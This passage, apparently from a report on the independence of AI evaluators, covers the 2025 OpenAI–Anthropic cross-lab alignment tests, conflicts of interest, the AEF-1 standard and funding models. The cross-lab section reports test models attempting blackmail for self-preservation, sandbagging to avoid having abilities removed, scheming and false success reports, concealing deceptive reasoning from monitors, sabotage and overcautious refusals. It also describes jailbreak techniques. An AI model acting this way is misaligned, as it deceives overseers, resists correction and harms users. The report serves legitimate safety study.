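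Meta also reported that StarCoder produced toxic text less than half as often as the Code Llama model closest to it in size, a result unfavourable to Meta. A company that wanted to rig the comparison could have left StarCoder out of the table. A favourable result is more believable from a rival than from a partner, and by the same reasoning, StarCoder's last place on TruthfulQA deserves more suspicion than its first place on ToxiGen.

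The first argument against counting the table as an outside evaluation is that the paper's purpose was to introduce Code Llama. Elsewhere in the paper, Meta points out that even its smallest model beats StarCoder at programming in several languages. Meta included StarCoder as a baseline, a model for readers to compare the new one with. It had little reason to find out whether a different prompt would have suited StarCoder better, or to read StarCoder's answers to learn why it did so badly on one test and so well on the other. Meta's discussion of the safety results doesn't mention StarCoder's scores.

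The choice of baseline can also make a new model look good without any cheating. Meta's Instruct models produced almost no toxic text, and only Meta's own Llama 2 Chat matched them. But the developers of StarCoder, a baseline, had disclosed no safety measures built into the model, so Meta was comparing models trained to be safe with one that was not.

By the time of the 2024 index, Meta also belonged to the same coalition as Hugging Face and ServiceNow, the AI Alliance, which promotes open AI development. The alliance launched after Meta had published the table, so it cannot have influenced that test, but a scorer would have to consider shared membership when judging any later one.

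On balance, the scorers applied their own rules correctly. Meta was independent of StarCoder's developers, it published the results, and the developers cited them. But the rules allow full credit for an evaluation of a code model's risks based on just two scores from general-purpose benchmarks, which is a bigger problem than Meta's rivalry with StarCoder. The public would have learned more if a competitor had tested StarCoder for leaked passwords and published its prompts than if a neutral university had run TruthfulQA.

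The 2025 edition of the index would probably not give StarCoder a point for Meta's table, because Meta had no contract with StarCoder's developers and tested the model after its release.

### Launch tables in 2026

Even within one paper, a company may test a rival's model on some benchmarks and copy its scores on others. Meta itself ran the safety benchmarks on StarCoder. But according to the captions, it took the scores from the StarCoder developers' own paper for writing code in different programming languages and for filling in a missing line. If those developers had cited these tables as outside evidence of StarCoder's abilities, they would have been citing their own results.

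The tables that companies publish now raise the same question. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, which Anthropic published in November 2026, reports results on the Remote Labor Index. In this benchmark, AI agents attempt real freelance projects, and the score is the share of projects where the result is judged at least as good as a professional's. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3% at high effort, while Anthropic's older Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra both scored about 21%. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced the benchmark in October 2025, the best agent scored 2.5%.

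Mazeika and colleagues designed the test and Anthropic reported these three scores, but that doesn't establish who ran the test. If Anthropic ran GPT-6 Astra on the projects, the 21% is a competitor's measurement, like Meta's measurement of StarCoder. Anthropic would then have decided which tools GPT-6 Astra could use and how much computing time it got, and such choices can change an agent's score a lot. If the benchmark's makers ran it, the 21% is a third-party result that Anthropic passed on, and OpenAI could cite the makers directly. If the figure came from OpenAI, it is a developer's own claim published on a rival's website. If Anthropic ran the two Claude models, their scores are in-house results.

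The benchmark measures capability, regardless of who ran it. An agent that can complete freelance projects might also be able to do similar work for a criminal, but the score doesn't show whether it would agree to. OpenAI could reasonably use the figure as evidence of what GPT-6 Astra can do, but would need other tests to assess the model's risks.

OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to test each other's models in 2025, but a company doesn't need a rival's cooperation to include the rival's model in a launch table. The rival therefore can't suppress a bad score, but it may also not get to point out a faulty set-up before publication. The company could remove much of the doubt by stating who ran the test behind each score and with what settings.

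## What happened when OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models?

In June and July 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and both published the results on 27 August. The two companies agreed to the tests and helped each other carry them out, whereas Meta had tested StarCoder without needing anyone's agreement. OpenAI called it the first major cross-lab exercise in safety and alignment testing. Alignment is how well a model's behaviour matches what its developer and users intend.

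Both companies have since replaced their tested models, so the results are an outdated guide to their products. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* pointed out that the exercise did not cover GPT-5, which OpenAI had already launched in early August 2025. The two reports are still useful for judging whether rivals make good evaluators.

### How the exercise worked

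OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 in *Findings from a pilot Anthropic–OpenAI alignment evaluation exercise* (2025). For comparison, it ran the same tests on four of its own models, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini, which powered ChatGPT at the time. o3 and o4-mini are reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The Claude models can also do this, and OpenAI usually left reasoning on. Anthropic tested the same four OpenAI models alongside Claude, according to *Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise*, an unofficial summary of Anthropic's report.

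| | OpenAI's tests | Anthropic's tests |
|---|---|---|
| Rival models | Claude Opus 4, Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, o3, o4-mini |
| Subjects | Conflicting instructions, harmful requests, false answers, scheming | Help with misuse, flattery, whistleblowing, self-preservation, sabotage |
| Method | Mostly fixed prompts, plus 13 agent scenarios | Long conversations led by Claude-based agents, plus hand-built scenarios |
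| Scoring | Largely automatic, with checks by researchers | Largely by Claude models |

Each company chose which of its existing tests to run. OpenAI accessed the Claude models through Anthropic's public API, as paying customers do. Both companies relaxed some of their models' external safeguards because these would have interrupted the tests. Ordinary customers, who use the models with the usual safeguards, might therefore have received fewer harmful answers than the testers did.

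### Resistance to harmful requests

OpenAI used a version of StrongREJECT, a published benchmark, to test whether the models would refuse harmful requests. It picked 60 questions on subjects that its policies prohibit and disguised each one in about 20 ways, such as by translating it or adding distracting instructions, for roughly 1,200 attempts per model. The main score covers only the most harmful tenth of these attempts, so it shows how each model does at its worst. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 clearly did worst, and the Claude models scored slightly below o3 and o4-mini.

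After reading many of the responses, the researchers concluded that errors by the automatic grader explained most of the gap between Claude and OpenAI's reasoning models. In one test, a landlord who disliked children, old people and disabled people asked what to tell prospective tenants instead of saying so. The grader passed Sonnet 4, which refused to help with discrimination, but failed Opus 4, which listed lawful criteria such as credit history and explained what the Fair Housing Act requires. In OpenAI's summary, the item on jailbreaks (attempts to get around a model's safeguards) begins with Claude's weaker result and mentions grading errors only at the end, so a hurried reader could miss the correction.

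The Claude models' one real weakness was that both were more likely than o3 to answer a harmful request phrased as a question about history. But whether an answer counts as a failure depends on whose rules apply. In one of OpenAI's examples of failure, the Claude models were asked how people promoted racism in the past, and they described segregation laws, propaganda and housing discrimination, much as a school textbook would. OpenAI had chosen the questions to fit its own policies, so the test partly measured whether a rival's model follows OpenAI's rules.

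Anthropic had Claude-based agents play users in thousands of simulated multi-turn conversations. According to the unofficial summary, GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini gave detailed help with making drugs, developing biological weapons and planning terrorist attacks, often after little more than a direct request. Sonnet 4 and o3 were about equally cautious. Opus 4 resisted better than the other three OpenAI models but sometimes gave in.

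The two sets of results match for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 but differ for o4-mini, which was among the most robust models in OpenAI's benchmark and among the most compliant in Anthropic's conversations. One possible reason is that Anthropic often gave the model permissive background instructions, while OpenAI tried to trick it with disguised questions. A company that relied only on OpenAI's benchmark could have thought o4-mini much safer than it was, which is the best argument in either report for having a competitor design and run its own tests.

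### Refusals, false answers and flattery

OpenAI also asked the models factual questions without letting them search the web. It reported that Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 declined to answer as many as 70% of the questions in these tests. On one set of short questions, both declined about a third of those on history, while on music Opus 4 declined 62% and Sonnet 4 declined 81%. Of the music questions they answered, Opus 4 got half right and Sonnet 4 got a quarter right.

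OpenAI's models almost always tried to answer, so they gave more correct answers and more false ones. The ratio of correct to incorrect answers was about the same for o3 and the two Claude models. For example, if two models are each right on half the questions they attempt, then out of 100 questions, a model that attempts 30 gives 15 false answers, and one that attempts 90 gives 45. Which is better depends on whether the user can check the answers. The difference matters less in ordinary use, since all the models did extremely well on such questions when they could browse.

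Anthropic tested for needless refusals in unusual and extreme situations and found the reverse pattern. In the summary, o3 has the highest rate, at about 4%, while Sonnet 4's is below 1%. These figures don't contradict OpenAI's, because declining to guess a singer's birthday is different from declining a strange but harmless request. But the choice of test can make either company's models look overcautious.

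Only Anthropic tested for sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. All the models did this to some degree. In the most worrying conversations, a simulated user described paranoid or delusional beliefs, and the model objected at first but later began to confirm them. This happened most often with GPT-4.1 and Anthropic's Opus 4. The researchers remained somewhat concerned about misuse and sycophancy in every model except o3.

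### Conduct in simulated tasks

Both companies also tested how the models behaved as agents with tools and a reason to misbehave. OpenAI designed 13 such scenarios with Apollo Research. In one, the model could get access to a powerful tool only by promising its supervisor never to use it, and researchers checked whether it broke the promise. In another, the model was given an impossible programming task, and researchers checked whether it falsely reported success. OpenAI ran every scenario 100 times per model and counted how often the model schemed, meaning it took a forbidden action or lied about what it had done.

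o3 and Sonnet 4 had the lowest average scheming rates. Opus 4 did worse with reasoning on than off, and o4-mini did about as badly as Opus 4 with reasoning on. Overall, there was almost no difference between the two companies' models. But OpenAI had developed nearly all the scenarios by searching for ones in which its own smaller reasoning models failed, which should make OpenAI's models look worse. If it did, equal scores would mean that Claude was somewhat more prone to scheming.

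When the researchers read the models' reasoning, they found that o3 usually wrote down any plan to lie in plain terms, while Opus 4 tended to avoid words associated with deception even as it prepared a misleading answer. That would make Opus 4's deception harder for a human or automatic monitor to catch. Both models sometimes worked out that they were being tested, and they may have behaved better as a result.

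Anthropic's scenarios were more dramatic. Every model from both companies would attempt blackmail to keep itself running if given a clear opportunity and a strong incentive. When models found evidence of large-scale crime inside an organisation and had broad permission to act, all of them occasionally reported it to outsiders, with Opus 4 doing so slightly more often than the rest. Anthropic also measured how well each model could carry out subtle sabotage. The Claude models succeeded most often, but the summary attributes this mainly to their greater general skill at agent tasks. o4-mini was relatively effective after allowing for differences in skill.

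These scenarios show what a model can do under pressure, but neither company tried to estimate how often models would behave this way in normal use. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they were "not acutely concerned" about high-stakes sabotage or loss of control with any of the models.

### How the companies reported the results

The companies published their reports at the same time, and OpenAI linked to Anthropic's report and recommended that people read both. This meets the 2023 transparency index's conditions of publication and citation. But OpenAI does not say whether Anthropic saw a draft or could ask for changes, or what the two companies had promised each other. METR disclosed such terms in its report on GPT-5.6 Sol, so readers of that report know more about the developer's influence over the text.

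Both companies disclosed weaknesses in their methods. OpenAI warned against exact comparisons because it knew its own models better and had more access to them than to Claude. Anthropic acknowledged that its scenarios were artificial and that using Claude to score the conversations might have introduced bias. For most of its tests, Anthropic also used software that didn't connect to OpenAI's models in the way OpenAI advised, which may have put the reasoning models at a disadvantage. Some of Anthropic's tests required the tester to write the opening words of the model's reply, which OpenAI's API does not allow outside users to do.

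OpenAI published excerpts from many conversations, including some in which its own models failed. In one, o3 reasoned about deliberately answering questions wrongly, on the grounds that a high score would lead the developers to remove some of its abilities. But OpenAI's researchers chose these excerpts, and readers cannot check the scores against a full record, which they can do with Stanford's HELM. In at least one case, OpenAI introduces a conversation as Sonnet 4's and then labels it Opus 4.

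Anthropic put more emphasis on releasing test materials so that people outside such partnerships could run the tests themselves. It had done this with its methods for studying blackmail in simulated companies. VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's reason for sharing, which is that there are so many ways to design these scenarios that "no single research team can explore the full space."

### Did either company change anything?

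OpenAI's report gives no example of a model change that resulted from Anthropic's findings. OpenAI says the findings broadly matched its existing priorities and the exercise was a chance to re-examine some of its own tests. It then describes GPT-5's improvements on sycophancy, false answers and misuse, but GPT-5 came out before the reports did, and OpenAI credits its own training methods for the improvements. Anthropic's results could have had some influence if it shared them privately before the launch, but OpenAI does not claim that they did.

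For the same reason, GPT-5's system card came out too early to cite the published results. Later cards describe newer models, and a test of o3 or GPT-4o provides little information about them. Someone has to repeat an outside test for each new model if it is to appear regularly in system cards.

OpenAI, in turn, recommended that Anthropic pay particular attention to Claude's refusals and false answers. It also concluded that standard testing software would make future exchanges easier, and that government institutes and other independent evaluators could be especially useful in providing it.

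### How independent is a rival?

Competitors have the skill to test advanced models and don't depend on the developer for their income. Brundage and colleagues argue that auditors should be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of confirming the company's preferred approach. In this exercise, OpenAI and Anthropic each set their own.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free from commercial influence, which a competitor can't be. A competitor might exaggerate its rival's faults, but the reports contain little sign of this. Anthropic judged o3 to be better aligned overall than its own Opus 4, even though Claude models did the scoring and the set-up may have handicapped o3. OpenAI reported that Claude was the best at following a developer's instructions when a user tried to override them, and it pointed out grading errors that had lowered Claude's scores.

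A less obvious worry is that rivals will go easy on each other. Each company knew the other was about to publish a report on its models, so both had a reason to be polite. Both also sell chatbots and benefit if the public hears that no leading model is seriously misaligned. Techzine's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests* (2025) reported the results in roughly those terms, though it also listed the concerns. OpenAI also used its report on Claude to promote GPT-5, which Anthropic had not tested.

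Rivals can also retaliate in ways that a university or a nonprofit can't. Anthropic later revoked OpenAI's access to its models in a dispute over its terms of service, according to a repost of *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*. The dispute shows how easily a developer can cut off a competitor that relies on its permission for access, whether or not it was related to the tests.

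Companies build tests around their own models, and this is the hardest problem to correct. In OpenAI's test of conflicting instructions, human testers had found the attacks by probing particular OpenAI models, and the researchers then replayed them on Claude. Claude's good score may only mean that it has different weak points. Trying to make the comparison fair could also distort it. OpenAI's models accept developer messages, an extra kind of instruction that Claude lacks, so OpenAI left them out. In one test, where the model played a maths tutor who must not give away answers, o3 scored above 0.98 out of 1 with a developer message. Leaving these messages out made the models easier to compare but removed a protection that real developers could use.

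The two companies also share some blind spots. Both relied heavily on automatic graders, and both tested models that were already on sale. Neither examined the other's security, its unreleased models or how it decides what to release, all of which Brundage and colleagues would include in an audit. So a rival's report of a specific fault is good evidence, especially if readers can see the conversation, but its general reassurance is much weaker evidence.

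### The second agreement

The pilot did not become a regular practice. In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the companies had come close to a new agreement. According to the Chinese financial news service 华尔街见闻 (Wallstreetcn), the agreement would have been legally binding, each company would have tested the other's commercial models through an API, with no access to unreleased ones, and both would have promised not to keep the other's data. Ehsan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI*, repeats a podcast's account that the companies reached the contract stage and then abandoned the plan "for unknown reasons".

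Ehsan, who writes for investors, suggests possible obstacles to cross-testing. One is distillation, in which a company trains a cheaper model on the answers of a stronger one. This seems a weak objection, because the proposal covered only models that anyone could already pay to use and barred the companies from keeping data. Legal liability is more convincing. If a rival warns in writing that a model is dangerous and the developer sells it anyway, people harmed by the model can use the warning in court. A company that refuses to take part avoids creating that evidence, so Ehsan expects cross-testing to last only if a rule applies to everyone. He also warns that two dominant companies could end up certifying each other and making it harder for smaller ones to compete, without making anyone much safer.

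The idea still has prominent supporters. Ehsan quotes Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, calling it "the smartest safety idea in months". In July 2026, Elon Musk proposed that leading companies review each other's models before release, with the government stepping in only as a last resort (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *Musk says frontier AI models should face peer review from rival labs*). This would go further than either the pilot or the abandoned agreement, because a warning could come in time to delay a release. It would also require companies to show competitors their unreleased products, which OpenAI and Anthropic's draft did not cover.

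Researchers at one company also continue to study other companies' models without a reciprocal agreement. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes leading models that sabotaged code, assisted fraud, mislabelled data and coached whistleblowers while working as agents. Two of the five authors work at Anthropic and one at the UK AI Security Institute. Researchers can do such work without lawyers negotiating a contract, but the other developers don't have to relax any safeguards or respond to the findings.

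The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three companies hoped to launch a safety standards body by early 2027, without government oversight. This body could supply the common testing methods that OpenAI found lacking in 2025, though its members would still have to agree to use them on each other. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) reported on 6 December 2026 that leading AI companies had agreed to hire outside safety auditors by the end of the month. These auditors need not compete with the developer, but they will depend on it for their fees.

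## Which ties to a developer weaken an evaluator's independence?

A developer can pay an evaluator's fees, own shares in it, or decide whether it may test the next model. The evaluator's staff may also hope to work for the developer. These ties can change a finding even if no one lies. For example, METR's estimate of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon depended heavily on how METR counted the model's attempts to cheat. An evaluator with a reason to please the developer might sincerely come to prefer the method that makes the model look safer.

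In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the field, quotes METR's test for whether a tie matters. METR staff write down the full details of a possible conflict and ask whether a reasonable outsider who read them would have "materially less trust" in the assessment. By this test, a tie can be a problem even if it had no effect on the result, because readers usually can't tell whether it did.

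### Ownership, board seats and shares

A developer that owns an evaluator or appoints its board can replace the evaluator's managers, cut its budget or end a project. Managers who know this will avoid provoking the developer, so it may never need to use these powers.

A smaller stake is harder to judge, especially when it belongs to a rival. In November 2026 OpenAI announced that Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of AI models, would be one of its embedded assessors. Bak-Coleman (2026) points out in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* that Anthropic had invested in Goodfire in April 2025. If Anthropic still has the stake, one of Goodfire's owners could gain from a harsh report on OpenAI. The announcements don't show whether Anthropic has kept the stake or has any say over Goodfire's work.

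Evaluators and their staff can also own shares in developers. An employee with $200,000 of shares would lose $20,000 if a damaging report cut the share price by 10%. Transluce, a nonprofit evaluator, holds no shares in developers. Its *Independence and Transparency Policy* also bars anyone with a significant financial interest in a developer from evaluating that developer's systems, even if the interest is held through a spouse, partner or dependent.

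### Fees, free credits and other business

A fee that depends on the result gives the evaluator a direct reason to distort it. Even a fixed fee creates a problem, because the evaluator wants the developer to hire it again. Kalkar and colleagues compare this with credit ratings before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid rating agencies to rate their securities, and a bank that didn't get the top rating from one agency could go to another. Securities backed by risky mortgages got top ratings, investors relied on those ratings, and the securities lost their value when the housing market collapsed.

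The comparison only partly fits AI evaluation so far. The banks wanted a particular grade, but METR and SecureBio publish findings without passing or failing a model, and developers have few evaluators to choose from. The pressure would grow if laws or customers required a favourable verdict and more firms offered one.

Some evaluators also accept free credits, which pay for the use of a developer's models. Transluce may accept them but must disclose them in the research that used them. In *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026) treat credits as weaker support than a philanthropic grant because a provider can withdraw credits at will. They examined 12 African evaluation projects and the roles of ten institutes in three international testing exercises. Evaluators who controlled the design of a test, but not the computers, money and model access it needed,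 had partial independence at most. This follows partly from the paper's definition of independence, which includes the ability to keep testing. The study also relied on documents, which can show who held control but not whether anyone softened a finding.

An evaluator with other business at stake can lose far more than its fee if its report is unfavorable. Accenture, which Anthropic chose as an evaluator in September 2026, helps businesses and governments deploy AI. If Accenture's customers use Claude, a report that Claude is unsafe could cost Accenture consulting work. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) presents this deployment work as an advantage, because Accenture knows how companies use AI in practice. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), would exclude embedded evaluators that have other significant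 commercial business with frontier AI companies.

### Staff who move and research done together

Developers can pay far more than nonprofits, so an evaluator's employees may hope to be hired by the company they are evaluating. According to Bak-Coleman, one person on METR's November 2026 assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, and said that Anthropic had understated this acceleration in its August risk report. These conclusions were not especially flattering to Anthropic, which is some evidence against a strong bias, but nobody knows what METR would have concluded without the job talks.

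People who used to work for a developer may still own shares in it, have friends there, or hold a grudge against it. Bak-Coleman gives the example of a researcher who left OpenAI, joined METR and worked on its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI. The report's conflict checklist did not mention the earlier job. A ban on former employees would deprive evaluators of expertise, since few people elsewhere have trained a frontier model. Scientific journals use a time limit instead. *PNAS*, for example, considers competing interests relevant if they arose in the 48 months before an author submits a paper.

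Joint research creates a similar tie without employment. Bak-Coleman also cites a consultant who advised OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, is listed as a contributor on the GPT-4o system card, and later co-wrote a Transluce report evaluating GPT-4o. Organisations can have this kind of tie too. Apollo Research helped OpenAI design its scheming scenarios, and OpenAI later listed Apollo's sandbagging tests in the GPT-5.6 system card. People who built a test with a developer have a reason to defend it, and may have adopted the developer's views on which dangers are worth testing for. But they may also have learned how to test the model properly, which outsiders often get wrong.

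### The need for future access

Even an evaluator that refuses fees, credits and job offers may need the developer's permission to test the next unreleased model. Adan and colleagues cite research which found that academics who depend on industry infrastructure face pressure to avoid results that might cost them their access, even without explicit censorship. This pressure probably affects the choice of tests and the wording of conclusions more than the numbers, which are harder to slant.

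Dependence on the developer for access is the hardest tie to remove. Disclosing it doesn't help much, because every evaluator that tests models before release has the same conflict. Even a government institute has it, unless a law entitles the institute to access. Researchers who test models already on sale depend less on the developer's goodwill, though a company can still close their accounts, as Anthropic did with OpenAI's. The tie disappears completely only when anyone can download the model, as with StarCoder.

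### What AEF-1 requires

AEF-1 is a standard and checklist for third-party evaluations that the AI Evaluator Forum published on 4 December 2025. The forum is a network of evaluators, and Transluce's *Governance* page states that Transluce founded and chairs it. An evaluator applies the standard to one evaluation at a time. Its main terms are as follows:

- Access: the evaluator can at least put open-ended queries to the system, and ideally can examine its internals.
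- Resources: the evaluator has enough computing power for repeated and exploratory tests, and enough time to be thorough.
- Autonomy: the evaluator decides the scope, the methods and how to present the results.
- Control (clause 2.2): the developer has no organisational or financial control over the evaluator.
- Policy (clause 2.3): the evaluator publishes a conflict-of-interest policy and follows it.
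- Disclosure (clause 2.4): the evaluator discloses potential conflicts relevant to the evaluation. The checklist asks about any stake that the developer's competitors hold in the evaluator, and whether anyone on the evaluation also works for the developer or a direct competitor.
- Recusal: people who own shares in the developer directly, or whose immediate family members do, take no part in the evaluation.

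The forum's open letter cites early adoption by Transluce, METR and SecureBio. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) reports that all three are founding members of the forum and that the European AI Office has endorsed key provisions. Early adoption shows that evaluators can work under the standard, but not that a developer would accept the same terms from a less established evaluator.

Bak-Coleman argues that the standard has many loopholes. Its rule on control covers only the developer under evaluation, so OpenAI could control an evaluator of Anthropic's models without breaking the rule, although the evaluator would have to disclose any stake OpenAI held. American heart associations are stricter about medical guidelines. A panel member with ties to the maker of a competing drug may join the discussion but may not vote on the relevant recommendations. The AEF-1 checklist also covers only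 present employment, not recent jobs, past consulting or pending offers. It covers shares held by spouses and dependents but not by siblings or parents, and it does not cover whether an evaluator's donors have stakes in AI companies.

These gaps are real, but Bak-Coleman's case is stronger against the checklist than against the standard. The standard's general duty to disclose relevant conflicts is broad enough to cover a job offer or a sister's shares. But people filling in a form tend to answer only the questions on it. METR could truthfully answer "No" to the question about simultaneous employment while a member of its team was discussing a job with Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's source for the job talks is METR's own list of disclosures, so METR told readers more than the checklist required. A question about jobs, offers and consulting in the past four years would make such disclosures routine.

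### How Anthropic's criteria compare

Anthropic writes in *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) that independent evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate and should not depend on it financially or operationally. Its criteria also include expertise in assessing frontier models, including an understanding of how evaluations go wrong.

This is stricter than AEF-1 about money. An evaluator that gets 40% of its income from one developer clearly depends on that developer, even if the developer may not control it. Anthropic's relationship with Accenture is therefore awkward. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better.

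Accenture's size partly protects its independence from Anthropic. Anthropic expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for embedded evaluation. Even if the full $1 billion went to Accenture, it would average $200 million a year, or about 0.3% of Accenture's annual revenue of roughly $70 billion. But Faculty, the Accenture business that leads the work, is much smaller, and its managers may care a great deal about keeping Anthropic as a client.

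Anthropic also decides itself whether an evaluator meets its criteria, whereas an evaluator that uses AEF-1 publishes answers that readers can challenge. Hugging Face, which is in early discussions with Anthropic, helped to develop StarCoder. It may be a rival as well as an evaluator, depending on how closely its models compete with Claude.

### Lessons from financial auditing

Publicly traded companies have long hired and paid the accountants who audit their books, so accountants have more experience of this conflict than AI evaluators do. The best-known failure is that of Arthur Andersen, which audited Enron, an energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts. In 2000 Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other services. The total was less than 1% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, but it mattered far more to the Houston office that did the work.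 The case suggests that a large firm's independence can depend on how much a client matters to the people writing the report. That is a reason to doubt the defence based on Accenture's size, although the case doesn't prove that the fees caused Andersen's failure.

The United States responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which bars auditors from selling certain other services to the companies they audit. Kalkar and colleagues would similarly forbid AI evaluators to sell advice or repairs to the developers they evaluate. The act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which inspects auditors' work. Kalkar and colleagues want a similar body to re-examine AI evaluations, choosing some at random and others because the stakes were high or someone had complained. This body could order more testing at the evaluator's expense and withdraw the licences of evaluators that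 did poor work.

Companies pay compulsory fees that fund the accounting board, but they still choose and pay their own auditors, subject to restrictions and inspections. This arrangement is harder to copy in AI because accountants have detailed rules for what makes a set of books correct, while AI evaluators still disagree about how to count a model's cheating.

### Who should pay?

Kalkar and colleagues go further than the accounting reforms by proposing that whoever pays for an evaluation should not choose the evaluator. Other funding models divide these roles differently.

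| Funding model | Who pays | Who chooses the evaluator | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct payment | The developer | The developer | The evaluator wants to keep the client |
| Philanthropy | Donors | The donors fund it, but the developer must admit it | Donors have their own interests, and grants run out |
| Voluntary industry fund | Developers jointly | The fund's managers | A developer can stop paying |
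| Compulsory levy | Developers, by law | An independent administrator | It needs legislation and new institutions |
| Government | Taxpayers | The government | Budgets and priorities change with politics |

An evaluator funded by donations doesn't depend on developers' fees, but its donors may still have ties to developers. In 2025 Transluce received 32% of its revenue from the personal holdings of Anthropic employees and 6% from those of OpenAI employees. These were unrestricted donations, and Transluce received nothing from the companies themselves. The figures count only people employed by a developer when they donated, not former employees or outside investors. If employees donate wealth that comes from company shares, Transluce's income partly depends on the success of companies it evaluates. Grants also tend to be short. In a call for proposals on AI evaluation with an April 2025 deadline,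 Open Philanthropy, a large grant-maker, expected to give $200,000 to $5 million over six months to two years.

Developers can also contribute to a common fund voluntarily. Kalkar and colleagues cite the International Accord, in which clothing brands pay for factory safety programmes on a sliding scale, but the Accord relies on brands choosing to join. Meta set up a trust, with $130 million over six years, to fund the Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions about users' posts. The trust means that Meta doesn't pay board members directly, but the board would run out of money if Meta stopped adding to the trust.

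Under a levy, developers must pay. American drug companies have paid fees towards the government's review of their products since 1992, but they can't pick the reviewer. Kalkar and colleagues propose a levy for AI, with a law requiring each developer to pay in advance according to how much evaluation its models need. An administrator independent of developers and evaluators would invite bids, and a committee would compare the bidders' expertise, security and conflicts of interest before looking at price. The developer could object to an evaluator only by documenting a conflict or a lack of qualifications. The administrator would pay for completed stages of work, with no bonus for a favourable result or for finding more faults. It would also hold a reserve for repeating disputed tests, and neither the developer nor the original evaluator could block a repeat.

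The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* proposes combining funding with accreditation. Tech Policy Press's *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* is modeled on Germany's TÜV associations, which began by inspecting steam boilers, and urges governments not to wait for a disaster.

A levy has the best chance of protecting evaluators from their clients, but it would also make its administrator the main customer of nearly every evaluator. Evaluators might then avoid upsetting the administrator or the politicians who control it. Government evaluators may face similar pressure, because a government that wants its AI industry to prosper may not welcome bad news about its leading company. No funding model gives evaluators access to a developer's systems, so even with a levy they would still depend on developers for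 access unless they had a right to it.

### What losing one client costs

Halden, an invented evaluator, has 32 staff. It spends $250,000 a year on each employee and $1.5 million on everything else, for a total of $9.5 million. Northgate, the developer of N1, pays Halden $4 million a year, and four smaller developers pay $1.5 million each. Halden's yearly income is therefore $10 million, which leaves a surplus of $500,000. It also has $1.75 million in savings.

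Halden reports that Northgate's next model helps people break into company networks, and Northgate moves to a friendlier evaluator. Halden's income falls to $6 million, which is $3.5 million less than its costs. Its savings will last six months. It has to dismiss 14 of its 32 staff to break even.

Halden's managers can estimate the cost of a harsh report before they write it. If they think it would raise the chance of losing Northgate from 10% to 60%, the expected cost in the first year is half of $4 million, or $2 million, which is four times Halden's annual surplus.

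Suppose a law requires the five developers to pay the same sums into a fund, and the fund's administrator hires Halden. Northgate would still owe $4 million after a harsh report, and the administrator would have no reason to replace Halden just because Northgate was angry. A harsh finding therefore doesn't reduce Halden's expected income. Halden could still lose the work if the administrator rotates evaluators or judges Halden's methods poor, but softening the report wouldn't prevent that.

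If contributions to the fund were voluntary, Northgate could withdraw its $4 million. If Halden were the only evaluator funded, it would lose as much as it would under direct payment. In a larger fund that supported four evaluators equally, each would lose $1 million, including the three that had said nothing about Northgate.

### Effective altruism and the evaluators

Bak-Coleman's broader complaint is about effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and has funded much of the work on catastrophic risks from AI. Bak-Coleman says that billionaires who invest in AI companies also fund charities that fund evaluators, and that staff move between the companies, charities and evaluators. The chief executive of Guidelight, a forum member, previously worked for OpenAI, for a philanthropic organisation linked to the movement, and for a university research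 centre that it funded. Bak-Coleman asks whether readers would trust an oil inspector with similar links to BP and Shell.

These links could let donors influence evaluators, but Bak-Coleman doesn't identify a finding that a donor changed. The direction of any influence is also unclear. A donor with shares in Anthropic would gain from a reassuring report, while a donor who fears an AI catastrophe might welcome an alarming one. It is easier to believe that donors affect which subjects evaluators choose. Kalkar and colleagues complain that evaluation concentrates on catastrophic risks and neglects the everyday harms of AI in places such as schools and workplaces. They add that ideological conflicts are harder to detect than financial ones, and that nobody yet has a good method for managing them.

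People involved in the forum responded to the first of Bak-Coleman's two articles by pointing to AEF-1. Transluce's policy contains a fuller answer. Transluce accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control or put a subject off limits, and by November 2026 it had done no paid evaluations. METR takes no payment from developers for its tests. These rules limit what a donor can demand, but they don't address Bak-Coleman's main point that the public may not trust evaluators with so many links to the industry, however honest the evaluators are.

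### Do evaluations serve evaluators or developers?

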